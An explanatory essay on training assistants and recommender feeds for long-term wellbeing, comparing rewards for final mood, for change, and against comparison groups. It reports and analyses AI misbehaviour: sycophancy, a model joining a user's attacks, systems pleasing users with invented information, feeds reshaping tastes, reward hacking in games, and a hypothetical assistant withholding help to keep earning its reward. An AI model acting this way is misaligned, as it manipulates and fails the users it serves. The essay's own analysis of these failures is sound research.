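A therapist with a recovery curve can check after a few weeks whether a client is getting better, but most assistants learn from ratings of single replies. These ratings work well when a rater can check the answer on the spot, as with a piece of code. They work less well in an example from Anderson and colleagues, in which someone keeps asking whether a vague text message means that the sender likes them. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer and would probably be rated well every time. But if the user asks every few days for two months, the same answer helps them avoid an honest look at the situation, and no single rating reflects that.

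Anderson and colleagues also cite a paper in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues (2026) on sycophantic models, which agree with users without good reason. These models made people more dependent on the system and weakened their intentions to help others.

Besides ratings, written guidelines influence an assistant's behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should treat people, and they train the models to follow them. OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency,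 human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

"Strengthening" describes a change in a person's abilities, which can grow even in a month when the person feels no better. The new document may not change much in practice. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers it similar to the old one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance in hard cases.

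In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and not to encourage reliance that they would reject on reflection. Anthropic calls the document a crucial part of training but warns that Claude might not always live up to it.

Both companies say they care about more than whether a user likes the next reply. But "long-term flourishing" could mean a high level of wellbeing or a rising one. A company can also train a model on such principles without finding out how its users' lives went.

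### A wellbeing mode that users choose

Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one opt-in mode trained and tested for long-term wellbeing. The ordinary assistant would stay as it is for tasks such as coding and summarising, where an immediate rating is a fair measure of success.

In the new mode, users would choose the assistant's role. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them when it matters. If the assistant disagreed, it would have to give a short reason based on the user's goals or on evidence, and the user could overrule it or switch it to another role.

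Developers would judge the mode partly by whether, days or weeks later, users regretted a decision, saw their situation more clearly or had made progress towards a goal. They could ask users in voluntary follow-ups and use the answers first to test the assistant and later, if the answers proved valid, to train it.

Of these outcomes, only progress is a change. Regret and clarity are levels measured later. When Anderson and colleagues refer to lower regret, they mostly mean lower than after a different conversation, rather than lower than before the user asked for advice.

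Late answers are hard to learn from. If someone says in June that they regret leaving their job, any of the eighty replies they read in April could be responsible. Working out which action caused a later result is called credit assignment, and Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways to make it easier:

- score each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty or see another person's point of view;
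- train a second model to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out, and use its predictions to reward individual replies;
- collect the eventual outcomes and compare whole conversations, which costs the most but avoids having to divide the credit among replies.

For the second method, they point to the safe form of reward shaping, which rewards changes in a score. They stress that this helps with credit assignment but not with choosing the goal. Their proposal therefore rewards change as a way of teaching the model to reach a good outcome.

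Critics could object that follow-up questions are unreliable and might turn into surveillance. Anderson and colleagues agree that measurement is difficult, and want companies to collect as little data as possible and only from volunteers. They add that companies already train on engagement, and that no one checks how this may affect people's lives in the long run. They also reject the objection that a coach button and new instructions would be enough, arguing that training a model for approval would keep counteracting those instructions.

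The charge of paternalism is harder to answer. Letting people choose the mode helps, but Anderson and colleagues admit that defaults and labels can still steer them. The mode is supposed to detect patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing distress or lost sleep, and then slow the conversation down or suggest a different role. But if the mode is optional, someone who mainly wants reassurance may never turn it on.

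### Training on a simulated user's final mood

Waiting weeks for real people's answers makes training slow, so researchers have used simulated users. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, in conversations of up to ten turns. A larger model played each user, with a personality, a problem, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, the larger model estimated how the user would feel and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100.

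The reward for the conversation was the final score divided by 100. Each user's starting score is fixed, so this reward ranks conversations with that user in the same order as the net change that *EmoLLM* rewarded.

On a test of similar conversations, the average final score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. By default, the same model played the users in training and in the test, so some of the gain may come from learning what that model responds to. In everyday chat, which the training scenarios did not focus on, the score rose less, from 37.8 to 62.1.

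The trained model praised users more and used deep empathy about eight times as often, while advice stayed rare. Wang and colleagues see this as a move from shallow solutions to real empathy. They also found that its advice tended to raise users' scores, whereas the untrained model's advice had lowered them. But the model's instructions were to improve a friend's mood or bring the two of them closer. Advice that doesn't help until next month can't raise a mood score within ten turns, so a model could do very well on this test without helping anyone solve a problem.

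Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue*, repeated this training with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. In one conversation they describe, the simulated user was a 23-year-old illustrator whose partner had forgotten her gallery opening and called her work a cute hobby. The model trained this way joined in her attacks on him, and her score fell from 40 to 10. Wei and colleagues also trained a model with their own method, which concentrates practice on the kinds of conversation that the model handles well only some of the time. That model talked about the effort she had put into her work and her wish for recognition, and her score rose to 98.

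Since the illustrator's score fell, the reward would have penalised the model for agreeing with her. So rewarding final mood doesn't always encourage flattery, but here it hadn't trained the flattery away either. Still, three raters who didn't know which model had produced each conversation rated both trained models higher. The untrained model averaged 2.3 out of 4, the model trained on final mood 3.0, and the model trained with the new method 3.5.

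A user's mood can also improve while the help gets worse. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* tested an emotional reward in a system that looks up information and makes bookings. Adding that reward alone raised simulated users' average sentiment from 0.342 to 0.404, on a scale from −1 to 1, but cut the share of completed tasks from 54.7% to 49.0%. The paper suggests that the system pleased users even when its replies contained invented or incomplete information. Rewarding both sentiment and task completion raised completion to 58.0% and sentiment to 0.352. With a different language model, however, the emotional reward alone slightly increased task completion, from 47.5% to 49.8%.

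### Why rewarding each improvement worked better

Wang and colleagues based their reward on how the whole conversation ended. Two later projects also used the changes from one turn to the next and got much better results on their own tests.

*MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) represents a simulated user's needs for understanding, comfort and encouragement to act with three numbers. A judging model updates the numbers after each reply, and their distance from zero measures how much the user still needs. The paper compares a reward based on the distance after each reply with one based on how much the reply reduced the distance.

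The next table, with invented figures, shows why the choice matters. I treat a longer distance as a larger penalty.

| Reply | Distance before | Distance after | Reward based on distance | Reward based on reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good reply to someone in distress | 10 | 7 | −7 | +3 |
| A poor reply to someone nearly satisfied | 2 | 3 | −3 | −1 |

The first reward is higher for the poor reply because that reply came at an easier moment. Subtracting the earlier distance removes most of the effect that the rest of the conversation had on the reply's score.

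This would not matter if the training compared different replies to the same message, because the earlier distance would be the same for all of them and both rewards would rank them identically. But practice conversations diverge after the first reply, so two later replies rarely answer the same message.

Zhang and colleagues compared replies in two ways. In the first, they compared each reply's immediate reward with the rewards at every turn of four conversations that began from the same prompt. In the second, they added up the discounted rewards from the reply's turn onwards and compared the total only with totals from the same turn in the other conversations. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on a test of emotional support. Before training, the model scored 13.3, which is coincidentally the same figure as in *RLVER*, on a different test.

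| How the training compared replies | Reward based on distance | Reward based on reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward, against all turns | 18.2 | 38.5 |
| Rewards from that turn onwards, against the same turn | 31.5 | 34.0 |

Rewarding the reduction was 20.3 points better in the first row but only 2.5 points better in the second. Zhang and colleagues explain that distances differ systematically between early and late turns, so comparing all turns together gave the model a misleading signal. Comparing replies from the same turn removed much of that problem and most of the advantage of rewarding change. That the advantage depended so much on how the training compared replies suggests that improvement isn't simply a better goal.

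The second row tests more than credit assignment, because its two rewards also add up to different totals. Adding up distances penalises every turn the user spends in need, while adding up reductions gives more weight to the end of the conversation. With the project's discount factor of 0.95 and a conversation that reaches the 15-turn limit, the sum of reductions puts almost half its weight on the final distance and spreads the rest over the earlier ones. Neither total favours a rising path over an equally good flat one.

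Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a different method in *EIBench*. Their 2,222 scenarios fall into four types: comforting someone, holding a boundary under pressure, repairing trust after the model's own mistake, and building rapport with a stranger. A simulated user's state has two parts, the strength of negative emotion and the relationship with the model. A final score of 0 means the user ended where they began, 100 means a realistic good outcome for that scenario, and −100 means a clear breakdown.

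All the trained versions of Qwen3-8B received a reward for this final score, and some also received credit for the change at each turn. The full method subtracted the conversation's average change from the change at each turn. For example, if a user's state changes by +6, −2 and +2 over three turns, the average is +2, so the replies receive +4, −4 and 0. These credits always add up to zero, so they favor the replies that helped most in a conversation without raising its total reward.

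| Training | Comfort | Boundary | Repair | Rapport | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −43.3 | −21.4 | −35.9 | +14.6 | −22.4 |
| Final score only | −6.2 | −16.0 | −14.1 | +22.6 | −4.9 |
| Final score and the change at each turn | +23.6 | −2.0 | +7.8 | +14.2 | +10.0 |
| The same, minus the conversation's average change | +43.5 | +0.2 | +15.6 | +37.8 | +22.4 |

The credits for each turn raised the average from −4.9 to +22.4. Some of this skill carried over to other simulated users: the fully trained version scored +16.6 when a model from a different company played the users.

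The third row of the table is the most useful for the question of direction. That version received extra reward whenever the user improved on average, and it did worse than the version that used improvement only to divide credit between replies. Extra reward for improvement was therefore not the best way to produce improvement. Zhu and colleagues think the extra reward interfered with the signal from the final score.

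Before discounting, the changes in both projects add up to the difference between the user's final and starting states, as in the earlier calculations. The trials therefore give developers a good reason to use change when training a model, but no evidence that a rising path is a better goal than a high level. To test that, researchers would need two rewards that rank whole conversations differently and an independent measure of success, such as how real users were doing some weeks later.

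### Refusals and longer conversations

Zhu and colleagues also tested 15 existing models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every one left simulated users worse off on average in the scenes that required holding a boundary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best average over all four types of scene, at +23.0, but scored −14.6 in these scenes. Qwen3-Max scored highest there, at −2.4, but it also played the users and tended to favour itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro came next at −2.5. Newer models may do better.

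Some of the harm was avoidable. In the conversations Zhu and colleagues read, some models refused rigidly, with little comfort or practical explanation, while others gave long, polite answers that didn't address the user's concern. The target was also modest, since a good outcome only required the user to be less frustrated, not happy with the refusal.

But sometimes the right answer makes a person feel worse. Suppose a man whose wellbeing is 5 out of 10 wants an assistant to agree that he can safely double his dose of painkillers. Refusing leaves him at 3 when the conversation ends, and agreeing leaves him at 7. A reward for his final level and a reward for the change both favour agreeing by 4 points. Only measuring his wellbeing over a longer period, or adding a separate rule against dangerous advice, would favour refusing.

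The fully trained Qwen3-8B scored +0.2 in the boundary scenes, so its users ended about where they had started. The model may have learned to refuse more tactfully, or it may have given way. The score does not distinguish these because it counts only the user's emotion and the relationship. Training on the final mood alone also produced a large gain here. In Wei and colleagues' repetition of *RLVER*, the boundary score on the same benchmark rose from −21.4 before training to −2.6. Their own method did better overall but reached only −6.3 in these scenes.

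The second warning sign is that conversations got longer. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, Zhang and colleagues combined their two ways of comparing replies and varied the weight on the one that counts later rewards. As that weight rose from zero to one, the average conversation on their test grew from about 26.9 turns to 32.3, an increase of 20%.

Zhang and colleagues consider the longer conversations desirable, because emotional support often takes time and a model that optimizes only for the next turn may end the conversation too soon. Results became more consistent when later rewards counted. But of the test's 30 cases, the model passed an average of 8.0 with no weight on later rewards, 9.0 with equal weights and 8.4 with all the weight on later rewards. When later rewards had more than half the weight, users spent more time talking without any clear benefit.

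A reward for change gives no credit for extra turns, so the model may have learned a slower but steadier style. Whatever the cause, a company that also earns money from the time users spend would have little reason to correct it.

A conversation published by Zhang and colleagues illustrates the concern. A simulated user arrives delighted at having learned to parallel park. Over twelve turns, the model praises her and she recalls a harsh driving instructor, childhood falls from a bicycle and humiliation in a school choir, until they are discussing her life story. The judging model recorded progress on all three needs after every reply. A real person might have found this moving, or might have been just as happy to leave after a few compliments.

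### What happens to real users' moods

Simulated users are a fairly good guide to which models people prefer. Zhu and colleagues collected more than 4,000 human judgments comparing pairs of models, and the resulting ranking correlated at 0.82 with the ranking from their main simulator. One exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rose from fourth place in the simulator's ranking to first in the human ranking, apparently because people liked phrases that put the model and the user on the same side. However, people may prefer a model without feeling better after using it.

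In *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), which Anderson and colleagues cite, McCain, Linthicum and colleagues at Anthropic compared the sentiment of people's messages at the beginning and end of real conversations about personal matters. On average, people sounded slightly more positive by the end. The researchers took this as a sign that Claude was not generally making negative feelings worse. They warned that they had measured the language people used within single conversations, not their emotions, and could not claim any lasting benefit.

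Regression to the mean could explain part of the rise, and many people end with thanks out of politeness, whether or not the advice was good. Unlike the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, the study had no comparison group.

This measure needs only the transcript, so a company could easily turn it into a reward. That would train its assistant to make people sound happier before they leave. It would be safer to have someone review a sample of the conversations in which people sounded worse at the end, with the users' permission. Some would contain bad advice, and in others the assistant would have been right to say no.

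## How would a recommender's objective change?

People often mention how they feel when they talk to an assistant, but they mostly write nothing while scrolling through a feed. The companies that run feeds therefore infer what users want from their behavior.

The social network X has published the code that ranks posts in its For You feed. PPC Land covered the release in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). For each post, a model predicts how likely the viewer is to like it, reply to it, report it and so on. X combines the predictions like this:

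Score = Σ weight × P(action)

P(action) is the predicted probability of an action, and the sum covers all actions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's account of an updated version of the code, counts about sixty predictions. The weight is 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. Suppose a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 2% chance of replying and a 0.1% chance of reporting it. The post scores 0.05 + 0.1 − 0.234 = −0.084. A duller post with a 5% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and no chance of a report scores 0.025 + 0.05 = 0.075, so it ranks higher.

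A developer who cared about wellbeing could add a prediction to the sum, such as how the viewer will feel after the session. Predicting this is difficult because people click often but rarely report how they feel.

Some platforms already use surveys to learn what clicks don't show. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey-based model that helps choose Facebook's short videos. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers "How well does this video match your interests?" and they answer on a five-point scale. Social Media Today reports that, by Meta's figures, the match between recommendations and people's true interests rose from 48.3% to more than 70%.

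But a video can match someone's interests without doing them good. A man frightened of an illness could truthfully give full marks to his tenth video about its symptoms. Meta also reports better retention, meaning more people come back. Denton and colleagues warn that systems built to increase retention can worsen addiction and weakened relationships, and they consider optimising feeds for long-term wellbeing an unsolved problem.

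A platform can also promote wellbeing without predicting it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment that added a small late-night bonus to the scores of videos reminding people to sleep. The bonus stopped for each person once a reminder had appeared in their feed.

### Three ways to score a recommendation

Suppose a platform can predict a user's wellbeing after a session. It could score a recommendation in three ways:

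- level: the user's predicted wellbeing after the session;
- own change: that level minus the user's recent level;
- group difference: that level minus the average level of similar users who didn't get the recommendation.

In an invented example, Ana's recent wellbeing is 8 out of 10 and Ben's is 3. The feed can show each of them a comedy sketch or a clip about a local walking group.

| Recommendation | Level | Similar users without it | Own change | Group difference |
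|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch to Ana | 8.4 | 8.3 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Walking clip to Ana | 8.2 | 7.8 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Sketch to Ben | 4.7 | 4.2 | +1.7 | +0.5 |
| Walking clip to Ben | 4.5 | 4.2 | +1.5 | +0.3 |

As before, ranking one person's options by level or by own change gives the same order, so the sketch comes first for Ana either way. Ranking by group difference puts the walking clip first, because Ana follows the comedian and most people like her would watch the sketch anyway.

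The scores disagree more when a platform compares recommendations made to different people, for example to decide whom to notify or which past recommendations to count as successes in training. Level ranks both of Ana's recommendations above both of Ben's, while own change ranks both of Ben's above both of Ana's. But 1.2 points of Ben's improvement are regression to the mean. The group difference excludes those points and ranks Ben's sketch first, followed by Ana's walking clip, Ben's walking clip and Ana's sketch.

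Even within one feed, scoring posts by level and by own change can produce different rankings once later steps adjust the scores. X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow its author. Suppose Ana's wellbeing has been at 9 this week, and her predicted level is 8.6 after a friend's post and 8.5 after a stranger's, which are changes of −0.4 and −0.5. The multiplier lowers the stranger's level score from 8.5 to about 6.4, as the designers would want, but raises the change score from −0.5 to −0.375, which puts the stranger's post first. X avoids this problem by moving negative scores into a narrow band just above zero before it applies the multiplier. A feed that rewarded change would need a similar step, because contented people will often have negative predicted changes.

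### Spacing, holding back and ending well

How much someone enjoys an item also depends on what they have just seen or heard. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, modelled how people tire of an item and recover:

Enjoyment = b − λs

Here b is the enjoyment of a fresh item, s is how tired the person is of it, and λ is how much that tiredness matters. At each step, s becomes γ(s + 1) if the system has just played the item and γs if it hasn't, where γ is between 0 and 1. A song therefore gets less enjoyable with each repeat and recovers while other songs play.

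Liu and colleagues prove that if all items are equally good and people tire of them equally fast, the best plan is to rotate through them. A system can do this without planning, by always choosing whatever the person would enjoy most right now. When the items differ, choosing this way may not produce the best plan. The next table adapts one of their examples. Song A has a fresh value of 47 and song B has a fresh value of 40, with λ = 8 and γ = 0.5.

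| Order | Enjoyment | Total | Last minus first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, B | 47, 43, 41, 40 | 171 | −7 |
| A, A, B, A | 47, 43, 40, 44 | 174 | −3 |
| B, B, B, A | 40, 36, 34, 47 | 157 | +7 |

A system that always picks the most enjoyable song plays A three times, after which the two songs are equally enjoyable. Skipping A for one turn raises the total to 174, the highest any order can reach. So a system that maximizes the sum of enjoyment levels over the whole session will space out its best items, even if it gets no reward for improvement.

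A system rewarded for the final level, or for the rise from first to last, plays B three times and saves A for the end. The listener loses 17 points of enjoyment as a result. The peak-end rule predicts that the listener would still remember B, B, B, A as the best of the three, so a survey at the end might not reveal the loss.

Ending well is also harder in a feed than in a playlist, because a feed has no fixed last item. The system would have to predict when someone was about to leave, and an excellent video at that moment might keep them up for another half hour.

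X already uses a simple rule to space out posts by the same author. An author's first post in a feed keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, with a minimum of 25%. Each drop is half the previous one, as in Liu and colleagues' model when γ is 0.5. The rule doesn't adjust for how quickly a particular viewer tires of a particular author.

### Feeds that change people's tastes

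In Liu and colleagues' model, a person tires of a song but always recovers the same taste for it. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, allowed tastes themselves to change, in three ways based on psychological research:

- familiarity: tastes move a fixed fraction of the way towards whatever the feed shows;
- surprise: tastes move towards content that beats the person's average past rating, and away from content that falls short of it;
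- adaptation: tastes drift back to a fixed baseline, whatever the feed shows.

Suppose a woman's interest in sport starts at 0, a sports video has a value of 1, and each one she watches moves her interest a tenth of the remaining distance towards 1. Her interest is 0.1 after one video, 0.19 after two and about 0.65 after ten.

Curmei and colleagues simulated how such users would respond to different feeds. Under the surprise rule, users' enthusiasm rose and then collapsed when a feed always chose their favourite content. Each good item raised the average that the next one had to beat, until a slight disappointment made users increasingly bored. A feed that tried to keep beating a user's recent level could have the same problem. But Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological experiment that found such swings, so their formula may be wrong.

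Another simulated feed showed only items in the direction the user's tastes had just moved. It did worse than a standard method when tastes were fixed, but when tastes shifted toward whatever was familiar, it did better on both average ratings and variety because it kept moving the user's tastes. A company that looked only at those two measures would have thought this feed was better.

More recent work has turned from ratings to emotions. *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (2025) proposes a system meant to promote emotional wellbeing. The paper acknowledges that such a system could unintentionally manipulate people's emotions, and calls for consent, transparency and user controls.

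*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a system can change the standards by which people judge it. In one example, a feed can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would rate the first one −100, but seeing it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one +100. His ratings would total zero after two and +100 after three. A system that maximizes the total rating over three or more steps will therefore convert Bob, even though he would have refused if asked beforehand.

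Rewarding change doesn't solve this problem, because Bob's ratings rise from −100 to +100, which looks like an enormous improvement. Using a comparison group doesn't solve it either, because Bob now rates his feed far more highly than a similar man who never saw the theories. A baseline determines what to subtract from Bob's rating, but not whether to use his judgment from before or after he saw the theories.

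The company could judge the feed by Bob's original standards, but if it first surveys him after his conversion, the feed's objective would favor keeping him a conspiracy theorist. Using original standards would also stop a feed from introducing someone to opera if they expected to hate it, even if they would come to love it. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe both influence that most people would object to and influence they would welcome, so the ratings alone aren't always enough to distinguish the two.

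Looking less far ahead doesn't reliably help either. A feed that counted only the next rating would leave Bob alone, but it would choose clickbait, which pleases people at first and later makes them trust the feed less. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. The most cautious one allows only actions that every possible version of the user would prefer to having no system at all, which in Bob's case means the feed does nothing.

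Asking people about their wellbeing is probably safer than asking them to rate the feed. When someone becomes a conspiracy theorist, their opinion of conspiracy videos changes more than how well they sleep. But a feed could still raise the wellbeing people report by lowering their expectations.

### What happened when researchers changed people's feeds

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment on pausing social media accounts, run before the 2020 US election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered about a quarter of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

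Leaving Facebook for the extra five weeks improved a combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. These effects would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to the 52.4th for Facebook and the 51.6th for Instagram. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the many outcomes in the study. For comparison, Allcott and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which psychological interventions such as mindfulness improved wellbeing by an average of 0.27 standard deviations.

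The experiment mostly compared these platforms with other apps, not with life offline. Other apps took up about three quarters of the time people saved by using Facebook less, and all of the time they saved by using Instagram less.

The choice of baseline also matters. In the study's comparison groups, emotional state fell by 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations around the election, so people who left Facebook or Instagram probably ended up slightly worse off than before the study, even though leaving had helped them. A system rewarded for change from each user's own recent level would have counted the break as harmful.

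Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit during and after the 2024 US election campaign. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to keep their normal feeds or get one of five alternatives. Two of these moved constructive posts up, and one of them also moved toxic posts down. The other three added reliable news, posts that challenged political stereotypes, or posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats.

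The alternative feeds slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties but had no detectable effect on wellbeing, measured by how often people had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. People's experiences on the platforms got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index that covered meaningful connections, useful learning and upsetting content. The decline came mainly from the feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes.

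A different feed might still improve wellbeing despite this result. Four of the five alternatives aimed to reduce polarisation and the fifth to increase knowledge of the news, and the extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media on their phones. Stray and colleagues also put a survey question in people's feeds each week. One of these questions asked whether reading the platform that day had made them angry, sad or disgusted. The study found no effect of the alternative feeds on the answers, possibly because few people replied.

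### Could a feed learn from changes this small?

The score in the Facebook experiment had a reliability of 0.79, so the error in one person's score has a standard deviation of about 0.46, on a scale where the scores themselves have a standard deviation of 1. The error in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.65, which is eleven times the effect of giving up Facebook for five weeks. One person's scores before and after the break are therefore almost no evidence of whether it helped.

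Large groups average out most of this noise. If people's scores before and after correlate at 0.6, the changes have a standard deviation of about 0.9. A trial would then need about 3,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06. With half a million people in each group, a platform could detect an effect of 0.005.

However, a feed has to choose individual items. Someone who sees 100 posts a day sees 3,500 in five weeks. If the whole effect of 0.06 came equally from all of them, each post would account for about 0.00002 standard deviations, and a trial to detect an effect that small would need more than 40 billion people in each group. In practice, some posts matter more than others, and a video that persuades someone to see a doctor could outweigh thousands of others. But the feed would have to find that video, and its benefit might not appear until months later.

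A platform therefore can't use changes in each user's wellbeing to train its feed to choose the next post. It could still find out which ranking rule is better by trying each one for several weeks on a large, randomly chosen group. Whether it compared levels or changes would then hardly matter, because random groups start out equal on average, so the difference between their final levels estimates the same effect as the difference between their changes. Subtracting the starting scores makes the estimate slightly more precise, but only if starting and final scores correlate at more than 0.5.

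Such trials would depend on people answering surveys, and only about 40% of Stray and colleagues' sample (3,739 people) completed the final one. To rank individual posts, the platform would still need a faster signal, such as a question about whether a video was worth the viewer's time. It could then keep or drop the whole ranking rule based on how the groups were doing some weeks later.

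## What new failures would a trajectory target create, and can they be prevented?

For one person with a fixed starting score, rewarding the change and rewarding the final level favour the same behaviour. New failures appear when a system, or the company running it, can influence the starting score, count the same improvement more than once, or choose whom to help. When researchers trained assistants on change, they used single conversations with simulated users, which gave the assistants little opportunity to do any of this. Schools and addiction services provide better evidence, because governments have judged them on progress and sometimes paid them for it.

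### Starting from a low score

Suppose a wellbeing app asks new users "What has been hardest for you lately?" just before it asks them to rate their lives. A woman who would have answered 6 thinks about her debts and answers 5. A month later the app asks only for the rating, she answers 6, and the app records a gain of one point. A company could cause this without intending to. If it tests ten sign-up pages and keeps the one whose users later improve most, it will tend to keep a page that makes people feel bad. A system could also make someone's first week actually worse, and a large enough bonus for a rising trajectory would reward it for doing so.

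Schools in England had a similar incentive. Teachers assessed children at age 7, at the end of Key Stage 1. If a primary school kept its pupils until 11, this result was the baseline for measuring their later progress, so low marks made the school look better. For infant schools, whose pupils left at 7, it was the final result, so high marks made them look better.

FFT Education Datalab's *We worry about teachers inflating results* (2015) compared infant schools with all-through primaries. Until 2003, external markers graded the tests, and infant schools had only slightly higher results. The gap widened sharply once schools assessed their own pupils, mainly because primaries gave lower marks. They became especially cautious about awarding Level 3, the mark for high attainers. When infant schools became part of all-through primaries, their apparent advantage faded. FFT Education Datalab doesn't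 call this cheating, because judging a 7-year-old's work is subjective and a teacher can decline to give a child the benefit of the doubt.

The gap was still there after the tests changed. FFT Education Datalab's *What can we learn from Key Stage 1 scaled scores* (2018) describes a later sample in which infant schools were more likely than primaries to place children with the same test score in a higher category. This comparison can't show which schools were wrong, but the history since 2003 suggests the primaries were.

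The government also tested the idea in an experiment for the Department for Education's *Reception baseline research* (2015). It told a random half of 153 schools that a test for 4- and 5-year-olds would count towards how it judged them, and told the others that the test was only for teaching. Children in the first group scored 61.8 marks on average, 2.7 marks (4.2%) lower than the 64.5 in the second. Because children in the same school tend to resemble each other, the true difference could be anywhere from 6.2 marks lower to 0.8 marks higher.

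Independent testers later retested 250 of the children. If schools had simply marked the first group down by 2.7 marks, that group should have gained about 2.7 marks more by the retest. It gained only 0.6 more, but this is weak evidence either way because so few children were retested. The experiment is consistent with manipulation but doesn't prove it, so the case against self-assessed baselines depends mostly on what happened after 2003.

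The narrowest fix is to have someone else measure the starting score with standard questions before the system does anything. England has moved in this direction. According to the Standards and Testing Agency's *Reception baseline assessment* (2026), children starting school now answer trialled questions, and software chooses which ones come next. School staff still have some discretion because they mark some of the answers. An app that copied this would have to make a distressed person complete a neutral survey before getting help, and might have to share sensitive answers with an outside firm.

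Moving the baseline further back creates a different problem. FFT Education Datalab considered judging junior schools, which take children from 7 to 11, by progress since age 5. The schools would have been accountable for two years before the children arrived. An assistant judged against a user's wellbeing six months before sign-up would likewise be blamed for a divorce during those six months.

### Holding help back

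A user whose wellbeing is at 4 could reach 7 this week if an assistant gave her a complete plan for dealing with her landlord. If it gave her the plan in weekly instalments, she might go to 5, then 6, then 7. Her wellbeing rises by 3 either way, so a plain reward for change gives the assistant no reason to delay. But suppose the developer awards one point for every week in which a user improves, perhaps because steady progress looks healthier than a jump. The instalments then earn three points and the complete plan earns one, even though her weekly levels add up to 18 with the instalments and 21 with the complete plan. Capping how much improvement counts in any one week has the same effect. Under either rule, a feed could score higher by saving a helpful recommendation, such as a walking group, for a week when it had nothing else to offer.

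Schools seem to ration too, for a slightly different reason. When a school's target depends on its pupils' past scores, a very good year makes the next year's target harder to beat, which economists call a ratchet effect. *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability* (Macartney, 2016) tested for this effect by comparing schools that teach different ranges of grades. A high fifth-grade score doesn't hurt a school that ends at fifth grade, because the harder target falls on the next school, whereas a school that runs through eighth grade has to meet that target itself. The paper found compelling evidence that schools distorted their teaching less when they had less time left to influence their pupils' scores.

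This is the best evidence for any of the failures here, because it concerns a measure of change and the theory predicted the response in advance. But the people involved understood the rules, whereas a feed would have to learn the benefit of delay by trial and error.

The fix is to count each gain once and give earlier gains more weight, as ordinary discounting does. But with discounting and no end date, rewarding change is equivalent to rewarding levels on a smaller scale, so the developer loses most of what made the trajectory target distinctive. Discounting also discourages help that should be slow. For example, a language tutor who translated everything would please a student sooner than one who taught the grammar.

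### Relapses and help that never finishes

Learning systems readily find ways to earn the same reward repeatedly. Dharna and colleagues describe agents trained to fight in the video game StarCraft II, where they earned a reward for damaging enemy units. When enemies had shields that grew back, the agents let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of destroying the units. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent circled indefinitely in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. Its boat kept catching fire and never finished the race, but the agent scored about 20% more than human players.

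An assistant rewarded for the change in a person's wellbeing within each session could benefit from relapses without causing them. Suppose a man drinks heavily every weekend and talks to an assistant every Monday, and his wellbeing score rises from 3 to 6 during each session. If the assistant told him about a support group that met on Saturdays, he would probably start Mondays with a higher score and improve less during the session, which would reduce the assistant's reward. The assistant could avoid this by not mentioning the group, and no one reading a single transcript would notice anything wrong.

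Carrying the score over from one session to the next removes this incentive, but it also penalizes the assistant for setbacks it didn't cause. It doesn't give the assistant a reason to finish either, because once a user is well and stays well, the score is the same whether the conversations continue or end. Whether they end then depends on other incentives, and Anderson and colleagues point out that usage-based prices and retention targets reward more interaction even when less would be better for the user.

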